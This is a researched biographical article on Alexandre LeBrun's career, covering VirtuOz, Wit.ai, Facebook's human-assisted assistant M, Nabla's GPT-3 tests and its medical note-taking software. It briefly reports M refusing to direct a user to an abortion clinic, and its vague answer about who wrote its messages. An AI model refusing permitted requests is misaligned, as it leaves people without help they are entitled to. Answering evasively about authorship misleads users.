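# Alexandre LeBrun: a career from early chatbots to chief executive of AMI Labs

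## Education, VirtuOz and Wit.ai, 2002 to 2015

Alexandre LeBrun is a French engineer and entrepreneur who runs AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), the Paris-based AI company that the computer scientist Yann LeCun chairs. Many sources spell his surname Lebrun or shorten Alexandre to Alex. He founded the chatbot company VirtuOz in 2002 and the language platform Wit.ai in 2013, then worked at Facebook from 2015 to 2018. He co-founded the medical software company Nabla in 2018 and became chief executive of AMI Labs in December 2025.

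AMI Labs works on world models, which predict how a situation will change, including as a result of an action. LeBrun contrasts them with large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. LLMs are prone to hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or has no basis in the input. LeBrun's first programs were far simpler, and their main problem was how long each one took to make.

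LeBrun has degrees from two French engineering schools, École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris, according to Aleph's *Alexandre Lebrun*, a short profile of him as co-founder of AMI Labs. The profile doesn't date either degree. Starmus' *Alex LeBrun*, a speaker biography, mentions only Polytechnique.

### VirtuOz

LeBrun started VirtuOz in Paris with Callixte Cauchois and Laurent Landowski. The company made virtual agents, which are programs on a company's website that answer customers' questions in ordinary language. Steve Adams, who later ran VirtuOz, said in Xconomy's *VirtuOz Says Virtual Agents are “Siri for the Enterprise”* that LeBrun expected the technology to eventually become a personal assistant for business and private life. Virtual agents were the part of that idea that a small company could sell in the 2000s.

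The simplest virtual agent is a search engine that accepts whole sentences and looks up a prewritten answer. LeBrun and his co-founders wanted to build something more capable. Xconomy illustrated the difference with a visitor to an auction site who types "I want to cancel my bid". A keyword search looks for pages that contain "cancel" and "bid". It might return the right help article, but it might also return one for sellers who want to remove somebody else's bid, and the visitor has to work out which applies.

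The agent was meant to do that work itself. It first infers the intent, which is what the visitor wants done, regardless of the wording. "I offered too much, can I take it back?" has the same intent, though it shares hardly a word with the help page. The agent then connects the intent to the visitor's own situation. Someone who has a bid in a running auction almost certainly means that bid, so the agent can go straight to the steps for withdrawing it. If the request is ambiguous, for example because the visitor has bids in two auctions, the agent should ask which one. The example is relevant because eBay was a client.

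VirtuOz's agents needed access to visitors' transactions to work, so the company had to integrate its software closely with each client's knowledge bases and website functions. This integration made the agents more useful than a search box, but VirtuOz had to build it again for each new client.

According to RISC's *VirtuOz conversational agents* (2008), the notice for a talk the company gave in May 2008, VirtuOz's software had a semantic analyser based on what is evidently Meaning-Text Theory, a school of linguistics that describes language as rules leading from one meaning to the many sentences that can express it. A separate module handled dialogue strategy, deciding what the agent should do next, and another tool mined old conversations for information that clients could use. As a next step, the company was working on Markov decision processes, a mathematical way to choose a series of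 actions when the result of each is uncertain. Every action leads to a new state with some probability and earns some reward, and the program looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In a dialogue, the state is roughly what the agent knows so far, and the actions include answering, asking a question or passing the customer to a person.

VirtuOz also wanted its agents to feel like someone to talk to, able to recognise a customer's tone and mood, and gave most of them a name and a face. The antivirus company Symantec had Nathan, AT&T had Charlie, PayPal had Sarah, the video game rental site Gamefly had Ryan, and Michelin had the Michelin Man. The personalities were thin, and Xconomy judged that nobody would mistake these agents for a person. Chloe, the agent on VirtuOz's own site, could answer questions about the company's history and prices but could not explain how its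 software differed from its competitors'. When she had no answer, she sent the visitor to a support form or a toll-free number.

An agent limited to answers its client has approved can misread a question or pick the wrong answer, but it cannot invent a refund policy. Hallucination in the modern sense became a problem for LeBrun only later, with programs that write their own sentences.

Customers could still reach a human. Cousseau (2007), in the conference paper *VirtuOz Interactive Agents*, described the agents as working with a client's customer service department. Adams told Xconomy that an agent was "one-tenth the cost of any human-assisted channel", but that companies should not use it to avoid talking to their customers. VirtuOz charged by the number of conversations a client expected each month, and some clients paid partly out of their marketing budgets because they saw the agent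 as part of their branding.

VirtuOz first sold in France, Germany and Britain, where travel companies and mobile phone carriers showed the most interest. By 2008 its clients included Voyages-SNCF, the French railway's travel site, and the carrier Neuf Telecom. In 2009 it moved its headquarters to Emeryville, California, to hire engineers there and pursue the larger American market. The same year, Mohr Davidow Ventures led its $11.4 million Series B round, usually a startup's second large round of venture capital. Galileo Partners, which had backed VirtuOz from the beginning, and the investor Eric Hahn also took part, according to van Lun on the trade site Chatbots.org. VirtuOz raised another $7 million in June 2011 by extending the round.

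At the start of 2012 VirtuOz had about 70 employees, a third of them in Emeryville, and Adams hoped to double the number of clients within the year. The timing looked good because IBM's Watson had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Apple had just put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone, which let Adams describe the product to executives as Siri for companies. The research firm Gartner predicted that 15 percent of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, would have virtual agents on their websites within three years. Before those three years were up, Nuance Communications, a large maker of speech software, bought VirtuOz and turned the product into Nina Web, part of Nuance's customer service range.

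### Conflicting dates and titles

Published accounts differ on when VirtuOz began, when Nuance bought it and who was in charge. French Tech Journal's *Alexandre LeBrun* dates the founding to 2000, while most others give 2002. The later date is better because VirtuOz itself used it in the 2008 talk notice, long before anyone was writing retrospective profiles of LeBrun. Xconomy's account places LeBrun's early thinking in the mid-2000s and counts only four years of European business before the 2009 move, which would suit a start around 2005. The company may have begun selling in earnest then, or the count may be imprecise.

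Nuance probably acquired VirtuOz in January 2013. French Tech Journal and Aleph put the sale in 2012, but the financial advisory firm Kroll's notice of the deal, *VirtuOz Has Been Acquired by Nuance* (2013), is dated January 10, 2013. Opus Research, an analyst firm that covers automated assistants, also gives January 2013. The two companies may have agreed terms in late 2012, which would explain the earlier year, but no published source confirms this.

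Sources disagree about how long LeBrun was chief executive of VirtuOz. Xconomy reported that Adams, who had run Sabrix, another company in Mohr Davidow's portfolio, took the job in 2009, when VirtuOz moved and raised money. French Tech Journal describes LeBrun as chief executive until the sale. Ohanian (2014), in *Wit.ai (YC W14) is Twilio for natural language*, called him "the founder and CEO of VirtuOz" without mentioning Adams. Speech Technology's *The 2016 Speech Industry Luminaries* (2016) says that LeBrun founded the company and "was CEO", which is true but incomplete. Xconomy's account should be preferred because it was reporting at the time and interviewed Adams as the sitting chief executive. By that account, LeBrun did not run VirtuOz in its last years. His title between 2009 and the sale is unclear.

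### Two explanations for a small market

VirtuOz had famous clients, but after ten years it still had only 70 employees, and most businesses did not have the kind of product it sold. LeBrun has given two explanations for this.

In a 2014 passage that appears in VentureBeat's *Wit.ai's API is helping developers easily add Siri-like language processing*, LeBrun wrote that no vendor, "including us", was getting interfaces like VirtuOz's widely adopted. He blamed the cost of setting them up. Each one VirtuOz built took three to six months and needed linguists and knowledge management experts as well as developers, he wrote, and smaller businesses could not afford that.

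More recently, in an interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, LeBrun put it down to timing and called the first company "20 years too early". People did not know what a chatbot was in 2002. Potential clients compared it to live chat with a human, which was itself new, and VirtuOz spent a decade trying to build a market. The quotation comes from Summify's *What Big Tech Missed And How Startups Can Still Win*, an automatic summary of the interview, so LeBrun's exact words may have differed slightly. He was probably comparing 2002 with 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

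On the first account the product was too expensive to make, and on the second the customers were not ready. The first seems more convincing for the later years. Executives were becoming more familiar with chatbots by 2012, when Adams found that they nodded along to the pitch, but an agent still took months of specialist work, however well the client understood it. LeBrun did have a reason to stress setup costs in 2014, though, because he was by then selling a product that promised to remove them.

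### How Wit.ai worked

After the sale, LeBrun was briefly vice president of special projects at Nuance, according to Speech Technology. He then started Wit.ai with the programmer Willy Blandin and, in most of the fuller accounts, Landowski again. VentureBeat and Opus Research name only LeBrun and Blandin. *Wit.ai*, a page by the investor Alven, lists all three, and an investor in the company is likely to know who founded it. Landowski later joined LeBrun at Nabla as well. VentureBeat dates Wit.ai's founding to October 2013, and Speech Technology dates it to early 2014, closer to the product's public launch.

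Wit.ai sold language understanding as a service that any programmer could add to an app or a device, rather than building finished agents. The app or device connected to the service through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program use another. LeBrun called this a "Twilio or Stripe model", after two companies that let developers add phone calls and card payments, respectively, to their software without knowing how telephone networks or banks work.

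SiliconANGLE's *How Wit.ai aims to use natural language processing to transform IoT* (2014) describes how developers used Wit.ai. In a web console, they set up what their app should understand by giving a few examples. The app could then send Wit.ai a sentence as text or audio. To convert speech to text, Wit.ai combined several recognition engines, including CMU Sphinx, an open-source system from Carnegie Mellon University. The software then worked out the intent and returned it, along with the details, as JSON, a text format made of labelled fields that other programs can read.

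Suppose someone is watching television and feels cold, a case that InformationWeek's *Facebook Acquires Voice Recognition Startup Wit.ai* took from the company's website. The person says "turn the heating up to 21 degrees". The thermostat's software sends the recording to Wit.ai, and a moment later it gets back something like this (simplified, with made-up field names):

`{"intent": "set_temperature", "temperature": 21}`

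The thermostat's software then reads the two fields and runs its ordinary command for changing the temperature, without having to interpret any language. That command is `Home.set_temperature()` in the company's own version of the example, which sedlav (2018) copied in *Wit.ai, Natural Language for Developers*. "Make it 21 in here" should produce the same fields. "I'm freezing" is harder because it implies the intent but contains no number, so the developer has to decide whether to raise the heating by a degree or two or have the device ask the user.

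Wit.ai divided the work differently from VirtuOz. In the auction example, VirtuOz had to infer the intent and connect it to the client's live records. Wit.ai inferred the intent but left the connection to the developer, who already knew the thermostat. LeBrun told the French newspaper *Les Echos* in October 2014 that any developer could add voice commands in five minutes and five lines of code. This was a sales claim, and it covered only the integration, not the design of a good voice interface, but it shows how far he had moved from projects that took three to six months.

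A few examples per intent may cover little of what users actually say. As DialPort's *Wit Speech API*, which reproduces the company's technical description, puts it, "there are millions of ways to say the same thing". LeBrun addressed this by pooling the examples that developers supplied. He told SiliconANGLE that there is "a lot of overlap in what people want", so when one developer enters an example, Wit.ai connects it to similar ones from others and adds it to a shared dataset. For example, developers building a lamp and a radio both need their software to understand "turn it down a bit".

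### The case for an open platform

Pooling is also why Wit.ai gave the service away. When LeBrun demonstrated it at Opus Research's offices in late 2014, he said he was keeping it free and open to get as much raw material as possible. He said that understanding improves a great deal with more queries and corrections from users. Free access attracts developers, and their users' sentences improve the service for the next developer. Opus Research contrasted this with Apple, which did not let outside developers build on Siri at the time.

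So "open" mostly meant that anyone could use the platform and that the language data was pooled. Developers could pay to keep their data private, and those fees were how the company made money. About 99 percent of developers were on the free plan, according to a *Les Echos* article that Alven (2015) reprinted. The figure is probably both support for LeBrun's bet, since nearly everyone was willing to share, and a sign that Wit.ai had very little revenue.

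The number of developers using Wit.ai grew quickly. SiliconANGLE reported more than 2,000 in March 2014, and by January 2015 there were 6,000, who had built hundreds of apps. Opus Research guessed that activity followed the usual 80/20 pattern, with a small share of accounts producing most of it, so the 6,000 figure reflects sign-ups more than serious users. There is less evidence of how well the service understood people. Wit.ai advertised itself as faster and more accurate than Siri, and SiliconANGLE repeated the claim without giving test results. An early customer, Riley Crane of TalkTo, an app for putting questions to local shops, praised its ability to turn free-form language into structured data.

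### Y Combinator and the sale to Facebook

Wit.ai joined the winter 2014 batch of Y Combinator, which gives young companies a little money and advice and introduces them to investors. In October 2014 Wit.ai announced a $3 million seed round, the first substantial investment in a startup. Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the other investors included New Enterprise Associates, Alven and Eric Hahn, who had also invested in VirtuOz in 2009. Wit.ai then had about ten employees, and *Les Echos* put its value at $10 million or more.

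Aleph calls Wit.ai "the first AI startup with a .ai domain", and Summify's summary of the Y Combinator interview includes much the same claim. The .ai domain belongs to the Caribbean island of Anguilla, and in 2013 few people connected it with artificial intelligence. The claim may well be true, but it seems to come from LeBrun and his present company, and nobody appears to have checked it against the domain's registration records.

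Facebook's approach came in an email from Mark Zuckerberg. According to Summify, the message landed in the spam folder, and LeBrun at first took it for a scam. Y Combinator also advises its founders to be wary of unsolicited contact from big companies, which often leads to low offers. The approach led to a deal, which became public in January 2015, about three months after the seed round. *Is Facebook channeling the power of Siri?* (Snyder, 2015), in *Fortune*, reported that Facebook declined to say how much it paid. *Les Echos* thought the price was well above the October valuation but had no figure.

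Facebook did not announce a plan for Wit.ai's technology. Reporters suggested that it might be used for voice input in Messenger, or for developer tools alongside Parse, Facebook's existing service for people who build mobile apps. The purchase clearly suited LeBrun's argument about data, because Facebook had more than 1.3 billion users and Opus Research thought that their messages and posts could enormously improve Wit.ai's ability to interpret language. The analysts also saw the purchase partly as a way to hire LeBrun and Blandin.

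The founders wrote in a blog post, quoted by VentureBeat, that the platform would stay open and "become entirely free for everyone". This ended the paid plan, the company's only known source of income, but Facebook could easily afford the loss. The number of developers kept growing, and by 2016 Speech Technology reported more than 45,000. LeBrun was still head of Wit.ai inside Facebook then, but he was spending much of his time on M, an assistant in Messenger that relied on human trainers to check its answers.

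## Facebook's assistant M and its AI research laboratory, 2015 to 2018

Facebook announced M in August 2015 as a text assistant in Messenger, its chat app. It could book a restaurant, buy a present, plan a holiday or dispute a cable bill. The software behind Siri and its competitors could handle only a limited range of commands. LeBrun's team wanted M to take almost any request, so Facebook hired people to do whatever the software couldn't.

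LeBrun later described how this began in *From Zuck's office to personalized healthcare*, an essay on Nabla's website. In March 2015, two months after Facebook bought Wit.ai, he asked Mark Zuckerberg for permission to hire "a few hundred concierges" and got it within 25 minutes. In 2002 he had expected bots to replace most customer service staff in about five years. He wrote that by 2015 he had concluded that sophisticated tasks needed a person and that AI should help that person.

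In the essay, LeBrun calls M "my" service, but David Marcus, who ran Messenger, said in late 2015 that Zuckerberg had come up with the concept. A second version of LeBrun's request appears in Summify's automatic summary of the Y Combinator interview, where he proposes hiring 100 data annotators, who label examples for training, and Zuckerberg tells him to hire 10,000. The summary doesn't connect this exchange to M, and its numbers don't match those in the essay, which is the safer source because LeBrun wrote it himself.

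### How M handled a request

When a user wrote a request such as "I'd like to send my mother flowers on Friday", M first used Wit.ai's software to identify the intent. In *Facebook's digital assistant blends AI with customer service staff*, Smith (2015) named the two statistical methods behind the software, both well established by then.

One was the maximum entropy classifier. It gives every possible intent a score *s* by adding up weights for features of the message, such as the words "send" and "flowers". It then converts the scores into probabilities:

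P(intent *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The other method, the conditional random field, labels each word in a sequence, taking the neighbouring labels into account. In this message it could mark "my mother" as the recipient and "Friday" as the date.

M then drafted a reply. According to Facebook's *Teaching machines to see and understand* (2015), M had learned that an order for flowers starts with questions about the budget and the destination. The draft went to a "trainer", a contract worker at Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park, California, who could send it, choose another suggestion or write something different. "The AI is supervised by the people," LeBrun said at the launch. Once the user had answered, a person still had to place the order, and Smith noted that staff also checked that purchases were reasonable and legal.

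The division of work between the software and the trainer depended on the task. When a user wanted a joke, the software fetched one from an online service and the trainer approved it if it was funny. When a user wanted a driving test appointment, the trainer phoned the motor vehicle department.

M's system recorded whether trainers approved or rewrote its drafts. It counted an approved draft as a good answer and a rewritten one as a correction, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. It also recorded the websites trainers visited and what they said on the phone. "Everything the trainers do, we record every step," LeBrun told *Wired*, in a remark that Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* repeated. He said M needed data that did not yet exist.

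Facebook soon added a memory network, a neural network that can look up stored information when it answers. Marcus said in November 2015 that the software had no good reply to a request for flowers six weeks earlier, but by then could suggest most of the conversation. Trainers still checked each message.

Facebook later seems to have relaxed that rule. *OK Facebook* (2017) describes a bot that estimated how likely its answer was to be right. It replied by itself when the estimate was high and asked a trainer when it was low. Raising the cut-off would let fewer mistakes through but give trainers more work.

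### The bet on human work

Facebook wanted to offer M to billions of people, so the software would have to handle most requests alone. LeBrun planned to get there in stages. A few thousand examples were enough for a first model built with Wit.ai's older methods. People using that model would produce more examples. At about a million, he said, "you go to Yann and get some deep learning". He meant Yann LeCun, who led FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory. Deep learning trains large neural networks to find patterns in huge amounts of data.

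Meanwhile, the service was very expensive to run. M started with a few hundred users in the San Francisco area and "a few dozen" trainers, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*, and Marcus expected to need thousands. LeBrun hoped the number of trainers would grow linearly while the number of users grew exponentially. But Messenger had 700 million users, and even one trainer for every thousand users would have meant 700,000 trainers.

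Keeping the test small limited its cost but also the amount of data it produced. Marcus said that the software might need another 10,000, 50,000 or a million requests on a single subject, such as flowers or car rental, before it could handle that subject well. As a hypothetical example, if 2,000 users each made one request a day and one request in twenty was about flowers, the service would receive 36,500 flower requests a year and take about 27 years to reach a million. M faced this difficulty because it took requests on every subject. In *Should I make a chatbot or a better FAQ?*, Leek (2016) relayed a report that Facebook's chatbot service, probably M, had raised its estimate of the number of examples needed to replace a person from tens of thousands to millions or more.

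Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the method was sensible and that M could learn to order flowers. He did not think it could learn to be a concierge any time soon, because a concierge's work is open-ended and full of nuance. He expected the software to master a growing part of that work, but not all of it. He predicted that M would still be no match for a real concierge a year later, even after hundreds of thousands of requests.

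Marcus and LeBrun did not really dispute the timing. Both said repeatedly that M would take a long time, and Marcus said that some people would always be involved. LeBrun expected to need trainers for years because users would bring harder tasks as the software mastered the easy ones. Unlike Etzioni, he thought that no kind of task was out of reach in principle. When a reporter asked M to draw a picture, a trainer drew it because nobody had made that request before. LeBrun said that Facebook's researchers could build a network to do it from a few hundred examples. Software learned to draw on request some years later, but from many millions of captioned images.

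Dennis Mortensen, whose startup x.ai made an assistant for scheduling meetings, worried instead that having people work alongside the software, and not just train it, might slow it down. He thought the company could end up automating small steps that help its current staff and collecting data that a fully automatic system would never need. He compared this to gradually adding automation to a car while a human keeps driving. Still, he agreed that well-recorded human work could be a shortcut.

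Human review also protected Facebook from embarrassing or harmful replies. Even with this review, the company was cautious, and M refused to direct a user to an abortion clinic. Marcus said that a startup could get away with problems that a company of Facebook's size could not. When a user asked who was doing the work, M answered "I'm AI, but humans train me", which was accurate about the system but left the user unsure who had written any particular message. M also stored home addresses and card details, which Marcus defended as fair if the service was worth more to people than the data they gave up.

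### Results and closure

M never got past its test phase. ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant* put the number of users at around 2,000, all in California. In Business Insider's *Facebook is killing off M*, a source close to the project said M never reached more than a couple of thousand people. A higher figure, about 10,000 by April 2017, is also in circulation. Even that would have been a tiny share of Messenger's more than a billion users.

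People answered more than 70 percent of M's requests, according to an outside estimate. Facebook did not publish a figure. MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* relayed a report that Messenger bots as a group could fulfil only 30 percent of requests without human help. That figure is easy to confuse with the estimate for M but doesn't confirm it, because it covered bots from outside developers.

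By the spring of 2017, LeBrun's old partner Laurent Landowski was leading M. On April 14, MIT Technology Review published Tom Simonite's article on the project, *Facebook's Perfect, Impossible Chatbot*. Landowski told Simonite that the team sometimes guessed it needed three or five years, "but maybe it's 10 years or more", a remark quoted by the design studio Big Medium. Etzioni's one-year prediction had proved correct.

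The same month, Facebook released a much more limited product to the public, M Suggestions, which scanned Messenger conversations and offered stickers, polls or a location-sharing button. Its suggestions could be badly out of place. When a reporter and a friend were discussing a novel about corpses drained of blood, it suggested making dinner plans, according to CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018).

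Facebook announced on January 8, 2018 that it was closing the original M, whose last day was January 19. It kept M Suggestions and offered the contractors other jobs. The company said it had started the project "to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant" and would use the results elsewhere. BuzzFeed News reasonably called the closure a change of course, since Marcus had told the same outlet in 2015 that M had a good chance of scaling and that Facebook would not be building it otherwise. In its official statement, Facebook did not mention cost or how much of the work the software had learned to do.

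LeBrun was more direct in his essay, calling M a "semi-failure" and mainly blaming its breadth. He wrote that it is hard to be good at so many things with a loose objective function, the measure of success that training tries to improve. An order for flowers succeeds if the right bouquet arrives on the requested day. It is much harder to score a holiday plan, and harder still to find one score that covers both tasks.

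He also wrote that the link between the software and the concierges was one of the hardest parts of the project. An assistant that keeps offering poor suggestions is a nuisance, like Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office. If a concierge needs longer to read and reject a draft than to write a reply, the software adds work. In a later talk, summarised in Thiga's *My journey building 3 AI-first companies* (2024), LeBrun used M as an example of combining human and artificial intelligence to good effect, so he evidently still thought the approach was right.

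In his essay, LeBrun presents M as a project to help human workers, but in 2015 Facebook was openly aiming for software that could handle most requests without help. The essay may make the original goal sound more modest than it was. In interviews at the time, LeBrun took a position somewhere between the two. He expected to keep trainers for years, but he also spoke of tasks becoming "scalable" once the AI had learned them.

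Gizmodo's *Facebook's Virtual Assistant M* was harsher, describing M as mostly human operators with a very early AI system around them. That fairly describes who did the work, but the drafting software did exist and improved, at least on flowers. It was limited by the technology of the time. M had to learn each kind of errand from recorded examples, whereas a modern LLM has already learned much about language and ordinary life from text before anyone gives it a task. M's failure is therefore weak evidence about what assistants can do now.

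### LeBrun at FAIR

LeBrun's other job at Facebook was in LeCun's laboratory, FAIR. It was separate from the product teams, and Facebook judged it much as a university would, by publications and citations. In 2015 it had about 50 people in New York, Paris and Menlo Park. AI research depends on large experiments that take a lot of programming and computing power, and LeBrun ran the engineering that supported the researchers. This description comes from Pear Healthcare Playbook's interview with him, *Lessons from Alexandre Lebrun, CEO and Co-Founder of Nabla*.

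Published accounts give LeBrun at least three titles. Pear Healthcare Playbook calls him head of engineering, and 20VC's *Why No Models Today Will Be Used in a Year* (2023) says that he "led engineering" there. French Tech Journal calls him director of engineering, while The Org, an online staff directory, lists him only as an "engineering member" of FAIR, from January 2015 to September 2018. Head of engineering has the best support because Pear's account is based on an interview with him.

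The dates of LeBrun's FAIR post are less certain. Pear Healthcare Playbook gives its length as almost four years, but that was his total time at Facebook, and he spent much of it on M. He was running the AI team behind M in November 2015, and in 2016 trade press still described him as head of Wit.ai. Since Landowski was in charge of M by April 2017, LeBrun probably moved to FAIR full-time between those dates. The two jobs may also have overlapped, because M used FAIR's research from the start.

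LeBrun began in Menlo Park, where the M team was based, and moved back to France while still working for Facebook. He told Pear Healthcare Playbook that he had been away for nine years. If he left when VirtuOz moved to California in 2009, he returned around 2018, near the end of his time at the company. The move could explain why some sources place him in Menlo Park and others in Paris. Facebook was expanding in Paris to recruit European researchers who did not want to move to the United States.

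LeBrun reported to LeCun at FAIR, according to Pear Healthcare Playbook, but little is on record about how they worked together day to day. They already had a shared problem in M. According to Digital Trends, LeCun said at a conference that Facebook needed to teach chatbots common sense if M was to become a complete assistant. He wanted machines to rely less on examples labelled by people, the kind M's trainers were producing. Facebook's 2015 post listed prediction and planning among the abilities M would need, and described a FAIR system that looked at stacks of blocks and predicted whether they would fall. It was right 90 percent of the time, better than most people.

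LeBrun has named only one FAIR project, Tamagobot. A Pear Healthcare Playbook interview describes it as an early version of an LLM and one of the first chatbots to learn from a large amount of data instead of following a hand-written decision tree. The interview gives no date or test results.

LeBrun remembered FAIR as a small, fast-growing group with "unlimited resources" and desks close to Zuckerberg's, which at Facebook marked a team as a priority. After nearly four years he wanted to build products again, because the research was impressive but had no real-world application. He left in 2018 to look for an industry where he could build a new version of M with a narrower range of tasks.

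## Nabla and AI in medical consultations, 2018 to 2025

LeBrun considered transport and healthcare for his narrower version of M. He visited hospitals, listened to consultations and talked to hundreds of doctors, according to Pear Healthcare Playbook. Health systems needed help, but many startups had failed trying to sell to them, and he hesitated. LeBrun writes in his essay that Yann LeCun then came to the office and said that AI would do the most good in healthcare and that "you guys should do it". LeCun became a founding investor in the new company and a long-time adviser, according to a Nabla press release (2025).

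LeBrun founded Nabla in Paris in 2018 with Delphine Groll and Martin Raison. Raison, the chief technology officer, had worked with him at Wit.ai and Facebook. LeBrun met Groll through other entrepreneurs when he was looking for someone to run operations, as Sheryl Sandberg did for Mark Zuckerberg. Laurent Landowski, LeBrun's partner since VirtuOz, became chief product officer.

### Testing GPT-3

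Nabla had not yet released a product when it got access to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was the largest LLM at the time and could learn a new task from a handful of examples, whereas M might have needed a million for flowers alone. *Doctor GPT-3* describes how the Nabla engineer Riera, the cardiovascular doctor Rousseau and the product manager Baudelaire tested it on six kinds of medical work, starting with the least risky.

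GPT-3 could book an appointment, but after a few messages it no longer applied a patient's 6 p.m. limit and offered 7 p.m. Given a four-page table of insurance benefits, it found the patient's charge for an X-ray but could not add up the charges for several exams. The team thought emotional support was one of its best uses, yet in one exchange it produced a reply endorsing suicide. Its summaries of medical documents were dangerously oversimplified and confused causes with consequences.

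GPT-3 did worst on medical knowledge. Some of its answers about drugs and doses were right and others were wrong, but all were in good English and without references. The team worried that a tired emergency doctor would trust a wrong answer because it was well written. In one diagnosis, GPT-3 ignored a girl's fever, a sign of a sinus infection called ethmoiditis, and mentioned a rash she did not have. In another, it missed a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung that can be fatal, and suggested some stretches, according to *GPT-3 Is No MD*.

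The answers also depended on a setting called temperature, *T*. An LLM chooses its next word with the same formula that M's classifier used for intents, except that it first divides each score *z* by *T*:

P(word *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

As the temperature *T* approaches zero, the top-scoring word takes almost all the probability, so the model keeps giving the same answer to the same question. With *T* at 0.9, GPT-3 gave two opposite answers to one question. A low temperature removes the contradiction, but the remaining answer can still be wrong.

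Riera and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready to help in real care, and that several models trained for narrow tasks still performed better than a single ambitious one. LeBrun had learned much the same from LeCun. LeCun read drafts of the article and cited it in public as evidence against relying on ever larger language models. According to The Next Web (2020), he compared that approach to breaking altitude records in the hope of reaching the moon.

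The article gave a few striking examples and did not measure how often each failure happened. The model is also long obsolete. According to Mayo Clinic Platform, later LLMs passed medical licensing exams, and combining several commercial models made diagnoses more accurate, but exam scores don't guarantee good decisions in a real clinic. UCSF CODEX's *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants* argues that the question is now whether people and AI can work together safely, rather than whether AI can be medically accurate. A model that can diagnose a condition correctly may still miss it because the patient left out a symptom.

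### From a women's clinic to doctors' notes

Nabla launched its first product, a digital clinic for women in France and the UK, on April 8, 2021. Users could read community content, chat with health professionals and keep their medical data in one place. The French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and other investors had put in €17 million before the app came out, according to Femtech Insider.

Hundreds of patients signed up on the first day. Medical privacy kept LeBrun and the rest of the non-medical staff out of the conversations, so he could not find out what any of the patients wanted. He complained that he couldn't "even talk to one user", whereas at Facebook his team had recorded every step that M's trainers took.

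Other clinics began asking for the software behind the service, and in 2022 Nabla started selling it to them. Its first customers included fertility clinics, a digital cancer care company and a virtual primary care provider in nine African countries. The women's app, which had served 25,000 people by the company's count, stayed open but was no longer the priority.

This second business did not last long either. In *Nabla*, Parkinson describes advising the company to drop it. Parkinson had built a similar platform, Sherpaa, and thought few clinics would pay for one designed mainly around messages. Nabla was also working on software that listened to online consultations, and Parkinson told the founders to concentrate on that. LeBrun later admitted that Nabla had made the common mistake of assuming somebody would pay for a good enough solution.

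Doctors' paperwork was a better business. LeBrun estimated that a doctor spends four or five minutes documenting a ten-minute consultation. In March 2023 Nabla released Copilot, a Chrome extension that transcribed video consultations and drafted summaries, prescriptions and follow-up letters. Twenty clinics in the United States and France were using the early version, according to *Digital health startup launches GPT-based Chrome extension to help clinicians with paperwork* in Becker's Hospital Review. A version for in-person consultations was due within weeks.

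Copilot ran on GPT-3, which Nabla's team had judged unfit for medical documentation less than three years earlier. OpenAI had improved the model since then. The task was also easier, because the software only had to condense a conversation it had just transcribed, and the doctor checking the result had taken part in that conversation. According to an article that GPT Newsroom (2023) reposted, most of the service ran on Nabla's own LLM by October 2023, but it still used OpenAI's newer GPT-4, which LeBrun called "still the gold standard", to check some of the output.

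More than 20,000 physicians were using Copilot by January 2024, when Nabla raised $24 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). A $70 million round in June 2025 brought its total funding to $120 million, according to Highland Europe's *Nabla Raises $70M Series C to Deliver Agentic AI*. By December 2025, Nabla counted over 150 health systems and provider groups as customers. By July 2026, it had more than 190 health systems and 100,000 clinicians, and handled 40 million patient encounters a year, according to HIT Consultant's *Nabla Names Former Bamboo Health Executive Brian Manning as CEO* (2026). The customer figures come from the company.

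### How the software writes a note

These products are called ambient documentation because the software listens in the background and nobody dictates. The clinician first tells the patient about the software and asks for consent. A speech recognition model transcribes the conversation, and an LLM condenses the transcript into a draft note. The clinician corrects and approves the draft, which then goes into the patient's electronic record. Some older services sent drafts to human scribes abroad, which took hours. LeBrun thought the delay made them a different product, because doctors want to close the file before the next patient comes in.

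Nabla added an automatic check that runs before the clinician sees the draft note. Raison and Humeau explain in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that the software splits each note into single facts and uses an LLM to look for proof of each one in the transcript and in the patient information it already has. It accepts only the facts for which it finds proof.

This check catches only some kinds of error. Suppose a patient says, "I stopped the warfarin in March." If the draft lists warfarin as a current medicine, the check should find the contradiction. But if the speech model transcribed "stopped" as "started", the draft agrees with the transcript and the check misses the mistake, unless the patient's record contradicts it. If the draft leaves out warfarin, there is no fact to check, and the doctor has to notice the omission from memory.

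Much therefore depends on how carefully doctors read the notes. In April 2023 LeBrun told the American broadcaster NPR that "the doctor will validate with one click" and that the report was right 99 percent of the time, according to MPR News' *Doctors are drowning in paperwork. Some companies claim AI can help* (2023). One click is not much of a review, and *Recognizing the Risks of Speech-to-Text in Medicine*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, warns that people get used to a system and check it less until "the human is simply not paying attention". A more accurate tool may make this worse, because a doctor who has approved 99 good notes has little reason to study the next one.

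By January 2024 Nabla was saying that only 5 percent of its notes needed adjusting. The company tracks errors partly through the changes doctors make, much as M learned from its trainers' rewrites, but that data doesn't include mistakes that doctors miss.

Asgari and colleagues directly measured errors in notes written by LLMs other than Nabla's. Clinicians examined 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47 percent and omissions at 3.45 percent, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They judged 44 percent of the hallucinations serious enough to affect care. If 1.47 percent of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes will have at least one.

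### Whisper and the deleted recordings

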